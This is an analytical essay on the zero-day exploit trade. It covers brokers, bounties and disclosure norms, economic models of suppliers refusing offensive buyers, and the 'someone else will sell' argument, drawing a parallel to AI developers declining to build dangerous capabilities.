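# What exploit markets reveal about professional norms against offensive AI work

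## How exploits are bought and sold, and which norms are being tested

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software or hardware do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to access or control a device. A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an n-day, which attackers can still use against anyone who has not installed the fix. Intelligence agencies, armies, police forces, spyware firms and some criminals buy exploits from a small, secretive international industry.

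Security researchers have argued for about thirty years over whether members of their profession should take part in the exploit trade, which continued throughout the debate. This history makes it possible to test the more general claim that a professional community can limit the supply of a dangerous capability by disapproving of work on it.

Zero-days are at the expensive end of the market, and most break-ins don't need one because a phishing email or an n-day is usually enough. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, compares a zero-day exploit to an F-35 fighter and an n-day to a commercial drone, because both can deliver a payload but only the F-35 reaches the hardest targets. Her study of the American and Chinese supply chains rests on interviews with about thirty people, many of them her colleagues in the industry, and much of what outsiders know about this market comes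 from similar insider accounts.

### One flaw and where it can go

Suppose a researcher working alone finds a bug in the way a popular phone messaging app reads incoming pictures. The bug may be worthless. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, gives estimates from interviews with practitioners that range from 0.5 to 50 per cent for the share of bugs attackers could use. She writes a proof of concept, which is code that shows the attack working once, on one version. A finished exploit must work on every version a target may be running and must rarely fail, because a failed attempt can leave traces. A single vulnerability is seldom enough to take control of a modern phone, so she must find others and join them into an exploit chain.

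DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated that finding a vulnerability in a widely used product and developing an exploit for it takes six to eighteen months of full-time work. Ablon and Bogart give a median of 22 days, but they count only the time after the researcher has found an exploitable vulnerability, and their data run from 2002 to 2016, when phones and browsers were easier to attack.

A researcher who finds a flaw can disclose it without being paid, though she may get public credit. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the maker first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, gives makers 90 days. Under full disclosure, she publishes at once, so the maker and any attackers start work at the same time. In either case, the maker normally fixes the flaw.

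A bug bounty is a reward that a product's maker, or a company acting for it, pays to outsiders who report a vulnerability so that the maker can fix it. In return, the payer mostly wants control over how the flaw is disclosed. Wordfence, a security company with a bounty programme for WordPress software, pays nothing if the finder or a third party handles the disclosure instead. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws in other companies' products, passes them to the makers and protects its own customers in the meantime. All of these buyers will generally accept a proof of concept, so the finder can stop at about the point where a seller to governments still has most of the work to do.

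A researcher who finishes an exploit chain can sell it to an exploit broker, who buys exploits from researchers and resells them, usually to governments or their suppliers. According to Help Net Security's *Crowdfense launches Vulnerability Research Hub for top security researchers*, a researcher submits a capability to Crowdfense, one such broker, which reviews it with her, agrees on a contract for the final product, and tests the code before paying. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists prices of $3 million to $5 million for zero-days in iMessage or WhatsApp, but these are advertised prices and don't show that any sale took place.

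Stephen Sims, who teaches exploit writing and sells his own work, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs* that someone who sells a bug to a broker cannot discuss it with anyone afterwards and may wait six months for the money. The seller may never learn where the bug went, and the maker of the affected software hears about the flaw late or never. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) describes chains in which one broker sells to another before anything reaches a government. It distinguishes brokers, who tend to sell single components, from resellers, who repackage a finished intrusion product with training and support for new customers, often across a border.

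It is unclear how much of the trade passes through brokers. A former broker told Ablon and Bogart that there was "no money or future in being a broker", and they found that established teams preferred to deal with customers directly. Eight years later, DeSombre Bernsen found that foreign researchers without government connections normally sold through middlemen, sometimes several layers of them, who added heavy mark-ups. Both accounts could well be right, since a gifted 24-year-old in another country lacks the contacts that a firm full of former intelligence officers has.

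Selling directly to a government contractor avoids the mark-up but is hard to arrange. In the United States, large defence companies hold most of the contracts and pass work down to small specialist firms. Many of the contracts are secret and require security clearances, which foreigners generally cannot hold. The customer may insist on reliability tests by an outside laboratory that competes with the seller, and the longer testing takes, the more likely the product's maker is to find and patch the flaw. Buyers generally demand exclusivity. Some lease an exploit, typically for about two years, and others subscribe to everything a firm finds, partly to hide which target they care about.

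Exclusivity is hard for even an honest seller to guarantee, because another researcher may also find the flaw. American agencies must submit the exploits they buy to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a review across departments that decides whether to tell the product's maker about the flaw so it can be fixed or keep it secret for use in operations. An agency with a pressing need can obtain a waiver.

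Criminals are probably the least likely buyers of this particular flaw, though people tend to imagine them first. Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* quotes Ablon as saying that only a very small part of the black markets deals in zero-days, which add little to ordinary cybercrime. Sellers there often offer the same flaw to several buyers, so exclusivity means little. No one in the transaction has a reason to warn the maker of the flawed product.

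Finally, she can keep the flaw. Researchers shelve bugs that are not yet exploitable and recheck them when new versions of the software come out. Some buyers limit how many vulnerabilities they hold for any one system, and pay a developer to keep an exploit in reserve for them. Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits and estimated that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's first discovery and its becoming publicly known. They also found that outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile after a year.

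People in the field sort these routes by colour. Ablon and Bogart classify them by who buys first and whether the maker learns of the flaw. Reports and bounties are white, sales for criminal use are black, and sales to governments and their contractors are grey. Grey-market trade is legal or tolerated, but secret and lightly regulated. Some participants object to the label and call themselves white because they break no law. An offensive buyer is anyone in the grey or black market who buys an exploit to use it rather than to have the flaw fixed.

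### Four norms that people run together

A norm against offensive work is a shared expectation that members of a profession will not build or sell certain capabilities, or will not sell them to certain buyers. It is backed by disapproval rather than law. People argue about at least four different rules of this kind as if they were one.

The most sweeping norm is that researchers should not build exploits at all. Taken strictly, this would rule out the work of Project Zero, whose staff write full exploits for flaws they are about to report, to learn how serious the flaws are. Wolf and Fresco, in *Ethics of the software vulnerabilities and exploits market*, reject such a rule for a large class of cases. They hold that finding flaws in proprietary software is ethically justified unless a weightier consideration intervenes, and so is building and selling exploits for flaws that are no longer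 zero-days.

A narrower rule allows building exploits but forbids selling them to anyone who will use them. It rules out brokers and contractors, even those working for a respectable government. Fidler (2015) describes the concern that supports this rule, which is that a state that buys flaws and keeps them secret leaves everyone who uses the product at risk, and that a global trade may also equip hostile governments and criminals. Views on what is acceptable have changed over the years. The Register's *So you’ve got a zero-day* (2018) noted that even the idea of selling vulnerabilities had been highly controversial barely a decade earlier.

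Many sellers accept only a rule against supplying abusive governments. Following it requires knowing the end user, which is difficult when exploits pass through a chain of intermediaries, so a seller can accept the rule in good faith and still break it. Adriel Desautels's American firm, Netragard, brokered exploits and had the Italian company Hacking Team as a client. Desautels discovered that Hacking Team had been supplying oppressive regimes when an intruder published its files in 2015. He stopped brokering exploits because, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, he could not tell who he was really selling to.

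A separate norm, that whoever finds a flaw should tell the maker before the public, concerns the order in which people learn of it. A researcher who publishes a flaw on the first day breaks this norm without selling anything. Selling the flaw quietly to an intelligence agency follows the norm's wording but defeats its purpose, since the researcher tells neither the maker nor the public.

If the person who found the messaging flaw sells her exploit chain to the intelligence service of a well-run democracy, she has broken the norms against building exploits and selling them for use, but kept the norm against selling to abusive governments. So evidence that people follow one norm is only weak evidence that they follow the others. Even if nearly everyone who reports flaws used coordinated disclosure, that would not show that anyone had refused to sell.

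### How a norm works without law

A statute applies to everyone in a territory, whether or not they agree with it, and the state punishes those who break it. A contract covers only the parties who signed it, and one of them can sue over a breach. A norm has no court or fixed penalty, so its supporters enforce it by withholding things from a colleague who breaks it. A conference committee turns down her talk, a hiring manager passes over her application, and former collaborators stop sharing tools and unpublished findings with her. They don't have to coordinate, but this works better if most people join in, because one willing employer may be all she needs.

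Such pressure works only if colleagues find out what she did, which is less likely because grey-market buyers demand silence. She must also care what her colleagues think. In a 2012 post to Dailydave, a security mailing list, an exploit developer who signed himself ben cheerfully described his work as milling gunpowder for "merchants of death" and wrote that he spent "approximately no seconds of any day" worrying about the ethics. One post cannot show how common this attitude was, but it does show that disapproval has little effect on someone who gets his income and esteem elsewhere. Exploit developers can get esteem from one another. DeSombre Bernsen describes an admiration for difficult work that they share across borders, even when their governments are rivals.

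Reputation can also help the trade. Secret sales are hard to take to court, so buyers and sellers rely on personal trust and word of mouth, as Roberts and colleagues also found. Discretion therefore recommends a researcher to people in the trade, though it might damage her standing elsewhere.

Norms, contracts and laws overlap. Desired Effect, which runs an exploit marketplace, announced in 2025 that researchers could set the "acceptable buyer demographics" for their work. If its marketing is accurate, the company has written a norm about customers into its terms of sale. But Ablon and Bogart reported that developers who license exploits cannot enforce limits on how customers use them. When a government restricts sales that the profession already condemned, a later fall in supply may be due more to fear of prosecution than to disapproval.

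### The parallel question about AI

Some AI researchers and companies decline to build, publish or sell dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of an AI model that could cause serious harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics predict substitution, meaning that a buyer refused by one supplier will get the same or a similar capability from another, whether a competitor, a government laboratory, or whoever next releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If the critics are right, those who refuse lose money and influence without making the world safer, but if they are only partly right, refusal may still delay access to the capability or make it more expensive.

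Exploits are an informative comparison partly because skilled labour has been so scarce. Interviewees told DeSombre Bernsen that thousands of people worldwide could probably find and exploit zero-days, and that perhaps a few hundred could learn to do it well. Experts consulted by Ablon and Bogart put the top tier at somewhere between 300 and 3,000. These are guesses, but even if the higher ones are right, the profession is small enough for a few dozen refusals to matter, which makes it a favourable setting for a norm. The scarcity may not last, because the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has been funding work to automate the building of exploit chains.

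The demand side is much less favourable. The main customers are states, which have large budgets, can train their own staff and regard the capability as a matter of national security. A norm that restricted supply to these buyers would be strong evidence for the general claim, but a failure wouldn't show whether norms work better against weaker buyers.

The same knowledge also serves both attack and defence, as in much AI research. Defensive companies and offensive vendors both recruit from hacking contests and bounty programmes, and many of Project Zero's researchers came from government or grey-market teams. If nobody learned how to attack software, soon nobody would be able to defend it, so any workable norm has to govern how people use the skill. AI developers face much the same difficulty with a model that finds flaws, except that a patch can stop an exploit from working, while developers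 have no comparable way to recall a model that people have already copied.

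## What economic theory predicts when some suppliers refuse

If some of the people who can write exploits refuse to sell them to offensive buyers, that could affect how many exploits those buyers get, what they pay, which of them find a seller, and how openly the trade happens. A simple model of supply and demand roughly estimates the size of the first two effects. Under some assumptions, half of all sellers could refuse and the number of exploits sold and their price would barely change.

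### Four places to look for an effect

The number of exploits that offensive buyers get matters most and is the hardest to observe. If a norm works, they get fewer than they would have without it, but not necessarily fewer than the year before. Fast-growing demand could hide the effect of a successful boycott, and a drop could come from phone makers improving their security. A long rise in exploit use while disapproval was spreading would be evidence, though not proof, that the norm wasn't working. A fall would be better evidence that it was working if it came soon after the disapproval and was larger in countries or specialities where colleagues disapproved more.

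Fewer sellers should also mean higher prices, but harder targets and richer buyers raise prices too, so a rise alone proves little. If buyers pay more and get less, supply has contracted, but better software security can also cause that. One way to distinguish refusal from better security is to track the gap between what attackers and software makers pay for comparable flaws. Harder targets make flaws more expensive to find, whoever buys them, whereas a refusal to sell to attackers should mainly raise the price attackers pay. If the gap stayed constant as disapproval grew, the norm probably wasn't stopping many people from selling to attackers.

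Disapproval seems to raise pay in other trades. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Brun, Schneider and Weber, 2020) found higher wages in work that people regard as immoral, in labour-market records and in a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, the people who minded immoral acts least were more likely to take such work. A similar premium in the exploit trade would suggest that some developers refuse such work, but it would also give the others a reason to accept it.

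A norm against supplying abusive governments could succeed without reducing the total number of exploits sold, if those governments got fewer or older exploits or paid more than other customers for the same ones. Sales (2018), in *Privatizing Cybersecurity*, repeats another scholar's inference that China and Russia probably pay extra because few companies will sell to them, and points out that this makes them attractive customers. He also expects shunned states to buy through intermediaries, either a government that brokers will still serve or a private company acting as a front. His example concerns internet filters rather than exploits. An American manufacturer sent thirteen filtering devices to a distributor in Dubai for delivery to an Iraqi ministry, but Syria, then under sanctions, obtained them. If shunned buyers can get current exploits this way with only a short delay and a small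 mark-up, the norm has achieved little.

Sellers who fear disapproval may also hide what they do. They might stop advertising, avoid conferences or describe their work vaguely. An industry that publishes its prices and sponsors hacker conferences is probably not under much pressure. Secrecy is weaker evidence that an industry is under pressure, because offensive buyers want secrecy anyway and a trade can become more secretive without shrinking. Secrecy also makes the other three effects harder to measure.

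### When half the sellers refuse

Let P be the price of an exploit. Sellers offer A·P^e exploits and offensive buyers want B·P^(−d), where A and B set the size of the market. The exponent e is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price rises by one per cent. The exponent d is the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases after the same price rise.

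Now a fraction a of suppliers refuses these buyers at any price, and the remaining suppliers are no different from them in skill or speed. The old price P₀ and the new price P₁ satisfy:

A·P₀^e = B·P₀^(−d)

(1−a)·A·P₁^e = B·P₁^(−d)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes A and B and gives the change in price:

P₁/P₀ = (1−a)^(−1/(e+d))

Buyers respond to the higher price along their demand curve, so raising this ratio to the power −d gives the change in quantity:

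Q₁/Q₀ = (1−a)^(d/(e+d))

The table uses an assumed value of d = 0.3, which means that a one per cent rise in price reduces purchases by 0.3 per cent. The two values of e are far apart because estimates from bug bounty data differ widely.

| Share of suppliers refusing | Quantity if e = 0.2 | Price if e = 0.2 | Quantity if e = 7.2 | Price if e = 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6% | +23% | −0.4% | +1% |
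| 50% | −34% | 4 times as high | −3% | +10% |
| 90% | −75% | 100 times as high | −9% | +36% |

These figures are illustrative, and the hundredfold price shouldn't be taken seriously because elasticities can't be expected to stay constant over such a range. The contrast in the middle row is more useful. With e = 0.2, even a quadrupled price gets only about a third more work out of the remaining sellers. With e = 7.2, a price rise of 10 per cent nearly doubles output, whether from those sellers or from newcomers.

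In both cases buyers spend more in total, because their purchases fall by proportionately less than the price rises. With e = 0.2, total spending rises to about 2.6 times what it was. Half as many sellers share it, so each earns more than five times as much as before. When buyers respond this little to price, a partial boycott is very profitable for the sellers who don't join it.

State demand is probably insistent in this sense. An agency that needs to get into a particular phone may have no good alternative, and even an expensive exploit costs little compared with its other spending. Sales writes that the FBI paid hackers at least $1.3 million in 2016 to get into the iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino shooting, after Apple refused to help. If d is 0.1 instead of 0.3, with e still at 0.2, a boycott by half the sellers reduces quantity by 21 per cent rather than 34, and the price rises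 tenfold. If d were zero, only a complete boycott would reduce the quantity. Criminals who can go back to phishing have a much higher d, so the same boycott should reduce the number of exploits they buy by a larger percentage.

### Skill, in-house teams and new entrants

The fraction a in the model is a share of output, which equals the share of people only if refusers are as productive as everyone else. When e is 0.2 and half the people refuse, quantity falls by 34 per cent if the refusers are as productive as the rest, by 62 per cent if they would have produced 80 per cent of the exploits, and by about 13 per cent if they would have produced only 20 per cent. Replacements might also write less reliable exploits, a loss that counting sales would miss.

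Sales thinks the grey market instead draws off the most capable researchers, because people who can find the most serious flaws can ask for the most money, and leaves less skilled ones to report bugs to software makers. If he is right, a survey showing that half the profession refuses to sell would overstate the effect on supply. The people who stay in the trade may also be the least particular about their customers. Brun and colleagues warn that society may suffer when people who don't mind immoral acts choose jobs where they can cause harm. So a strong norm against all offensive sales could weaken the narrower norm against supplying abusive governments, by driving out the sellers who would have refused to supply them.

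Buyers can also train their own staff. Discussing export controls, Sales predicted that if France and Malta stopped their companies from selling to the United States, it would turn to American contractors, sellers in countries without controls, or its own employees. A buyer facing a boycott has similar options. In the model, the cost of producing an exploit in-house caps the price. If e = 0.2, half the sellers refuse, and in-house work costs twice the old market price, the price doubles instead of quadrupling. Purchases from outsiders fall by 43 per cent, but the buyer's own staff make up much of the difference, so the total number of exploits falls by only 19 per cent. Counting only market sales would therefore make the norm look more than twice as effective as it was.

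A boycott should have its largest effect in the short run, because the number of people who can write a good exploit hardly changes over a few months, so e is low. Over ten years, high pay attracts students to the work and e rises. A norm might counteract this by making the trade unattractive at any given level of pay, but the effect could be slow enough to miss. For instance, if a tenth of the workforce left each year and half of their successors refused offensive work, the refusing share would rise from zero to about 20 per cent after five years and 33 per cent after ten.

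### Selling the same exploit twice

An exploit is information, so the seller still has it after the sale, whereas the model treats it like a tonne of steel, which only one customer can use. One willing seller could supply every offensive buyer in the world with a way into the same phone, however many of her colleagues refused. Exclusive contracts limit this, though a buyer cannot easily check that the seller keeps to them.

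Information is also hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value without seeing the details, and once they've seen them, they can leave without paying. Guo, Hata and Babar (2020), in *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits*, designed an auction to address this problem. They call offensive buyers "offenders" and anyone who buys to fix the flaw, usually just the product's maker, a "defender". In their model, a defender fixes the flaw as soon as it learns the details, which makes the exploit worthless to every offender.

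Time in their model runs from 0, when the exploit is ready for sale, to 1, when it would have stopped being useful anyway, perhaps because the software has reached the end of its life. The seller tells the defenders about the exploit at a chosen time t. Offenders get the exploit's value to them between 0 and t, and defenders get the value of being safe between t and 1. At the start, the seller shows the full details to all the offenders, who otherwise couldn't tell whether the exploit was new to them. Offenders typically have many exploits already, according to a companion paper, *Optimizing Affine Maximizer Auctions via Linear Programming* (2020). The defenders learn only what the exploit can do. Then everyone bids, with the offenders in effect paying to delay the fix. Offenders can't just take the details and leave, because the seller would respond by telling the defenders sooner.

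Guo and colleagues work through an example with a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, using prices from the first half of the 2010s. An offender values the exploit at between $80,000 and $200,000 over its whole life, and Google values fixing it at between $500 and $15,000. The offender's interest declines steadily to zero over the period, while Google's stays constant. The seller knows these ranges but not the exact values. Write θ₁ for twice the offender's total value and θ₂ for Google's value, both in thousands of dollars. To earn as much as possible on average, the seller picks the t that maximises:

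(2θ₁ − 400)(t − t²/2) + (2θ₂ − 15)(1 − t)

The terms in θ are "virtual valuations", which are the buyers' values adjusted for what the seller must leave them to make them bid honestly. If the offender values the exploit at $150,000 and Google at $10,000, then θ₁ = 300 and θ₂ = 10, and the best t is 0.975, meaning the exploit lasts for 97.5 per cent of its natural life. The offender pays $102,400 and Google about $219. Raising Google's value to the $15,000 maximum lowers t only to 0.925.

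The threat to tell Google has to be real, and under this formula the seller sometimes carries it out. When the offender values the exploit at less than $100,000, the seller usually does best to tell Google immediately, even though the offender would have paid far more than Google. Giving up these sales forces offenders who value the exploit more highly to pay more.

Probably no one could run such an auction. Real buyers generally demand exclusivity, but the offenders in the model all use the exploit at the same time, and everyone has to trust the seller to tell the defenders when agreed. The model also favours defenders too much by assuming an instant fix, since many people install patches late. But it does show a difference between two ways of refusing. A researcher who turns down offensive buyers and keeps quiet withholds one exploit, while one who also reports the flaw to the software's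 maker disables any copy that offensive buyers already have. Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year, which suggests that this second effect is real but modest.

Reporting also complicates the test based on prices. Sales argues that when more researchers report flaws to makers, attackers will pay less for an exploit because it is likely to stop working sooner. Silent refusal should raise the price attackers pay and reporting should lower it, so a norm that led to both could reduce supply without changing the price much.

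### "If I do not, someone else will"

People who sell exploits often defend themselves by saying that the buyer would get the same thing elsewhere. Arms exporters make the same argument. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) notes that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both argued that if Britain stopped its defence industry from operating, someone else would supply the arms.

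In the supply and demand model, this is exactly true only if d is zero or e is infinite. When very few sellers refuse, each exploit they withhold reduces the total by d/(e+d) of an exploit, and other sellers make up the rest. If d is 0.3 and e is 0.2, the total falls by 0.6 of an exploit for each one withheld, so the defence is a bad one. If e is 7.2 instead, the total falls by 0.04, and the defence is nearly right.

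The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover worries that this reasoning would excuse almost anything, even contract killing, since someone else is always willing to do it. He still finds the argument hard to answer for those who, like him, judge actions by their consequences.

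One of Glover's replies deals with very small effects. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit does any villager noticeable harm, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a sale that adds 0.04 of an exploit to the world's supply still does a small harm. If it makes more sense to count in whole exploits, the sale has a 4 per cent chance of adding one.

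Glover finds the question "what if everyone did that?" less useful. The philosopher David Lyons had pointed out that a full description of the act must include the fact that a replacement is waiting. If every scientist took such a job only when an equally good substitute would otherwise have taken it, the result would be the same. Glover gives more weight to side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do something more useful, which the person who takes it might not have done. His refusal may make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to confine the habit to the office. Some of these effects can grow through what Glover calls a spiral, where the number of people who do something influences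 how many others will. But he concedes that side effects don't always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

Others object that it is unfair to profit while colleagues make the sacrifice. Glover accepts this only where one person's failure to help burdens the rest, as when someone stops pushing a car uphill. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of ethics course notes, answers that unfairness can be bad whether or not it burdens anyone. The complaint fits the exploit trade quite well, since refusals raise the price for those who keep selling.

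Another reply drops the claim about consequences and holds that people should refuse to take part in wrongdoing even if it will happen anyway. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Bernard Williams had defended something similar, arguing that people lose their integrity if they treat their moral feelings as mere inconveniences. Glover thinks this gives too much weight to avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing when other people suffer as a result. A refusal on these grounds could be admirable without reducing the supply of exploits. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), the working paper by Brun and colleagues, suggests that the motive is common, since the higher pay for immoral work seemed to reflect a wish not to be involved.

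The defence that someone else would sell anyway is stronger when the replacement would behave worse, for example by selling to governments that the first seller would have refused. That may well happen if the people who remain are the least scrupulous. This defence doesn't excuse someone who sells to anyone who pays, because no replacement could be less selective.

Economists have asked whether competition makes people more willing to act on the excuse. Dewatripont and Tirole (2024), in *The Morality of Markets*, show that under certain assumptions it doesn't. Suppliers in their model choose both a price and a standard of conduct, and care about social welfare as well as profit. More competition makes it easier to lose a customer to a less scrupulous rival. It also pushes prices down, so that each customer brings in less profit and is less worth a compromise. If prices can move freely, the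 two effects cancel exactly. Each supplier chooses the standard x at which:

αW′(x) = c′(x) + φ′(x)

Here α is the weight the supplier gives to welfare, and W is the welfare effect of each unit sold. The production cost per unit is c, and φ is how much less the product is worth to the buyer, in money, because of the supplier's scruples. The primes mean the change in each quantity for a small rise in x. The number of competitors doesn't appear in the equation.

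The result applies to suppliers who weigh consequences in proportion to how much they sell, so it doesn't cover someone who won't sell to a spyware firm at any price. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that strong competition can push the most ethical suppliers into losses unless they lower their standards. Ponthière and Stevens (2025), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, argue that less ethical suppliers drive the most ethical ones out. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, identify another condition, that buyers can see how each supplier behaves. If buyers see only the industry average, φ′ shrinks to φ′/n, where n is the number of suppliers. Each supplier then bears the full cost of its good conduct while the whole industry shares the reward. Exploit vendors rarely say who their customers are, so a government that would pay more for a scrupulous vendor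 may have trouble finding one.

In experiments reported in the 2017 working paper version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, participants did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, and were more inclined to use it when no such norm existed. The published version, by Bartling and Özdemir (2023), says more cautiously that the data are consistent with a clear norm having this effect.

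Ziegler and colleagues got a more discouraging result when they let participants earn money from trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, so that one refusal could reduce the total, 16 per cent tried to make trades that brought them a tiny gain and did comparatively large harm. When any trader could serve the whole market, 83 per cent did. Participants in both markets judged the trades about equally inappropriate, so a survey of their moral views would not have predicted the difference. The increase also appeared in groups of only people with typical moral preferences, so a few unscrupulous traders could not have caused it. Participants who saw information from earlier sessions suggesting that many others were trading also traded more themselves. A researcher who tells colleagues that refusal is pointless because others will always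 sell may therefore help make that claim true by encouraging them to sell.

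## What researchers argued about disclosure and sales, and how the norms were enforced

Security researchers have argued in public about one another's conduct since the 1990s, on mailing lists, at conferences and in the comments under blog posts. For the first fifteen years or so, they argued mostly about when to publish a flaw and whether to take money for reporting it. Selling flaws to people who would use them seems to have become a main subject only around 2010, when a few firms began to do it openly. The profession persuaded most researchers to tell the maker about a flaw before telling the public, but that norm didn't address sales.

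### From publishing at once to telling the maker first

In the 1990s, researchers posted flaws in full, often with working exploit code, to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993. In his June 2012 essay *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier says that finding flaws mainly brought notoriety, and researchers had to publish to get it. He also thinks full disclosure did good, because publicity forced software makers to issue patches and fear of bad press gave them a reason to write safer software from the start.

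Many software makers opposed full disclosure. In October 2001, after a summer of damaging internet worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called it "information anarchy" in an essay. He complained that researchers who published exploit code were giving worm writers instructions, and he asked them to stop. Makers promoted what they called "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published at once was irresponsible. Microsoft later switched to the more neutral term "coordinated disclosure".

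Both camps assumed that the maker would hear about the flaw and fix it, but they disagreed about how much warning the maker should get and how much detail the public needed. A researcher who quietly sold a flaw to an intelligence agency would have caused none of the harm Culp described.

Schneier writes that the change took years and lasted because it paid. Successful researchers could get lucrative consulting work, and a reputation for treating makers considerately helped. Cencini, Yu and Chan similarly describe professionals who built reputations and earned a living by reporting flaws, which offered technical challenges much like those attackers face without requiring anyone to break the law. If Schneier is right, disapproval of full disclosure worked because it matched researchers' career interests. Stopping sales through disapproval is harder because researchers have a financial incentive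 to sell.

### Whether to take money for a report

Decipher's *Lawyers Bugs and Money When Bug Bounties Went Boom* dates the first bug bounty to 1995, when Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in a test version of its browser. Nine years later, Mozilla began paying $500 for critical bugs. When 3Com started the Zero Day Initiative in 2005, a security company called iDefense was already buying flaws in other companies' products and reporting them to the makers. The initiative published one advisory that year, according to Gorenc (2020) in *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative*.

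People objected to these programmes even though the programmes bought flaws to have them fixed. KrebsOnSecurity (2010) describes a heated panel in 2006 at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver, where several people from the industry attacked the Zero Day Initiative. The criticism evidently didn't deter many sellers. By KrebsOnSecurity's count, the two programmes reported 62 of the roughly 175 flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2009. The Zero Day Initiative had published more than 7,500 advisories by 2020.

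At the same conference in March 2009, three well-known researchers, Charlie Miller, Alex Sotirov and Dino Dai Zovi, declared "No More Free Bugs" and said that in most cases they would stop giving software makers free reports. *Hugs Not Bugs* (Sutton, 2009) describes an opposing camp that thought researchers were morally obliged to hand over their findings for free. Michael Sutton, who had run iDefense's buying programme, sided with the three. He calculated that paying $5,000 for each of Microsoft's 46 critical advisories in 2008 would have cost $230,000. Even if each advisory covered two flaws, the total would have been less than the salaries of three or four experienced bug hunters.

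The slogan sounded like an invitation to sell to anyone, and some colleagues objected. Julien Tinnes asked on the Dailydave mailing list what harm there was in reporting flaws directly to vendors, and whether the campaign was meant to push prices up. Miller (2009), in *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, replied that he was "all for responsible disclosure" and simply wanted the people who did it to be rewarded. He argued that rewards would lead more researchers to look for flaws, which would make the public safer.

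The campaign was nonetheless a boycott of the software makers who fix flaws, and it could pressure them only by leaving their customers exposed. In another message, Miller reasoned that if "good guys" stopped reporting flaws while everyone kept looking for them, attackers would exploit more of them and makers would suffer. In a further post, he wondered what would happen if nobody reported any bugs for a year. Rutkowska (2009), in *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, doubted that makers would care, unless perhaps many of the researchers turned to crime. Another list member, who signed as sinan, wanted an open market in exploits and complained that Microsoft had worked to get a vulnerability auction taken off eBay several times in a row.

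Makers began to pay more often. Forbes reported in March 2012 that Facebook was offering a few thousand dollars for a bug and Google up to $3,133.70. The campaign may have hastened this, but makers were also competing with other buyers, and nobody seems to have counted how many researchers withheld reports.

Offensive buyers were already in the market in 2009, and the two camps said little against them. Sutton noted that governments and criminals would pay for flaws and didn't want them patched. Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors* listed a government agency among the buyers a researcher could try if the software's maker wouldn't pay, without judging the idea. It also quoted Miller, who was astonished that a contestant named Nils had used an Internet Explorer 8 flaw to win $5,000 at the conference's hacking contest. Miller thought $50,000 was a low price for the flaw.

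### Schneier's warning and the sellers' reply

In 2012, a team from the French exploit seller Vupen broke into Google's Chrome browser at a contest sponsored by HP. The team had declined to enter Google's own contest, which paid $60,000 but required winners to explain their methods. Vupen's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, told Forbes he wouldn't share the technique with Google "for even $1 million", because he wanted to keep it for his customers. Those customers were government agencies, which analysts said paid around $100,000 a year just for the right to buy from Vupen's catalogue.

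Bekrar's first two companies published the flaws they found, and Vupen at first helped some software makers with patches. He changed his approach after taking $1.5 million in venture capital and finding that keeping flaws secret paid much better.

Schneier's 2012 essay warned about this kind of career. Fame and consulting work had encouraged researchers to publish flaws, but governments and their suppliers now paid for silence. Schneier expected more researchers to choose the money, which would leave more flaws unpatched. He also expected software makers to spend less on security once they had less bad press to fear, and he worried that programmers might plant flaws in their employers' products and then sell those flaws. The growing market would also give police forces, armies and intelligence agencies a strong interest in keeping everyone's software vulnerable.

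Adriel Desautels's firm, Netragard, answered him in *Selling zero-day’s doesn’t increase your risk, here’s why*. The firm called it absurd to expect researchers to work for nothing and said some software makers had responded to early reports with legal threats. Dai Zovi had made similar complaints in 2009, writing that people who reported flaws had no whistle-blower protection and that makers had put pressure on researchers' employers. The problem continued after the first bounties. In 2016, Kesan and Hayes were still objecting in *Bugs in the Market* that governments let makers sue researchers who planned to demonstrate serious flaws at conferences.

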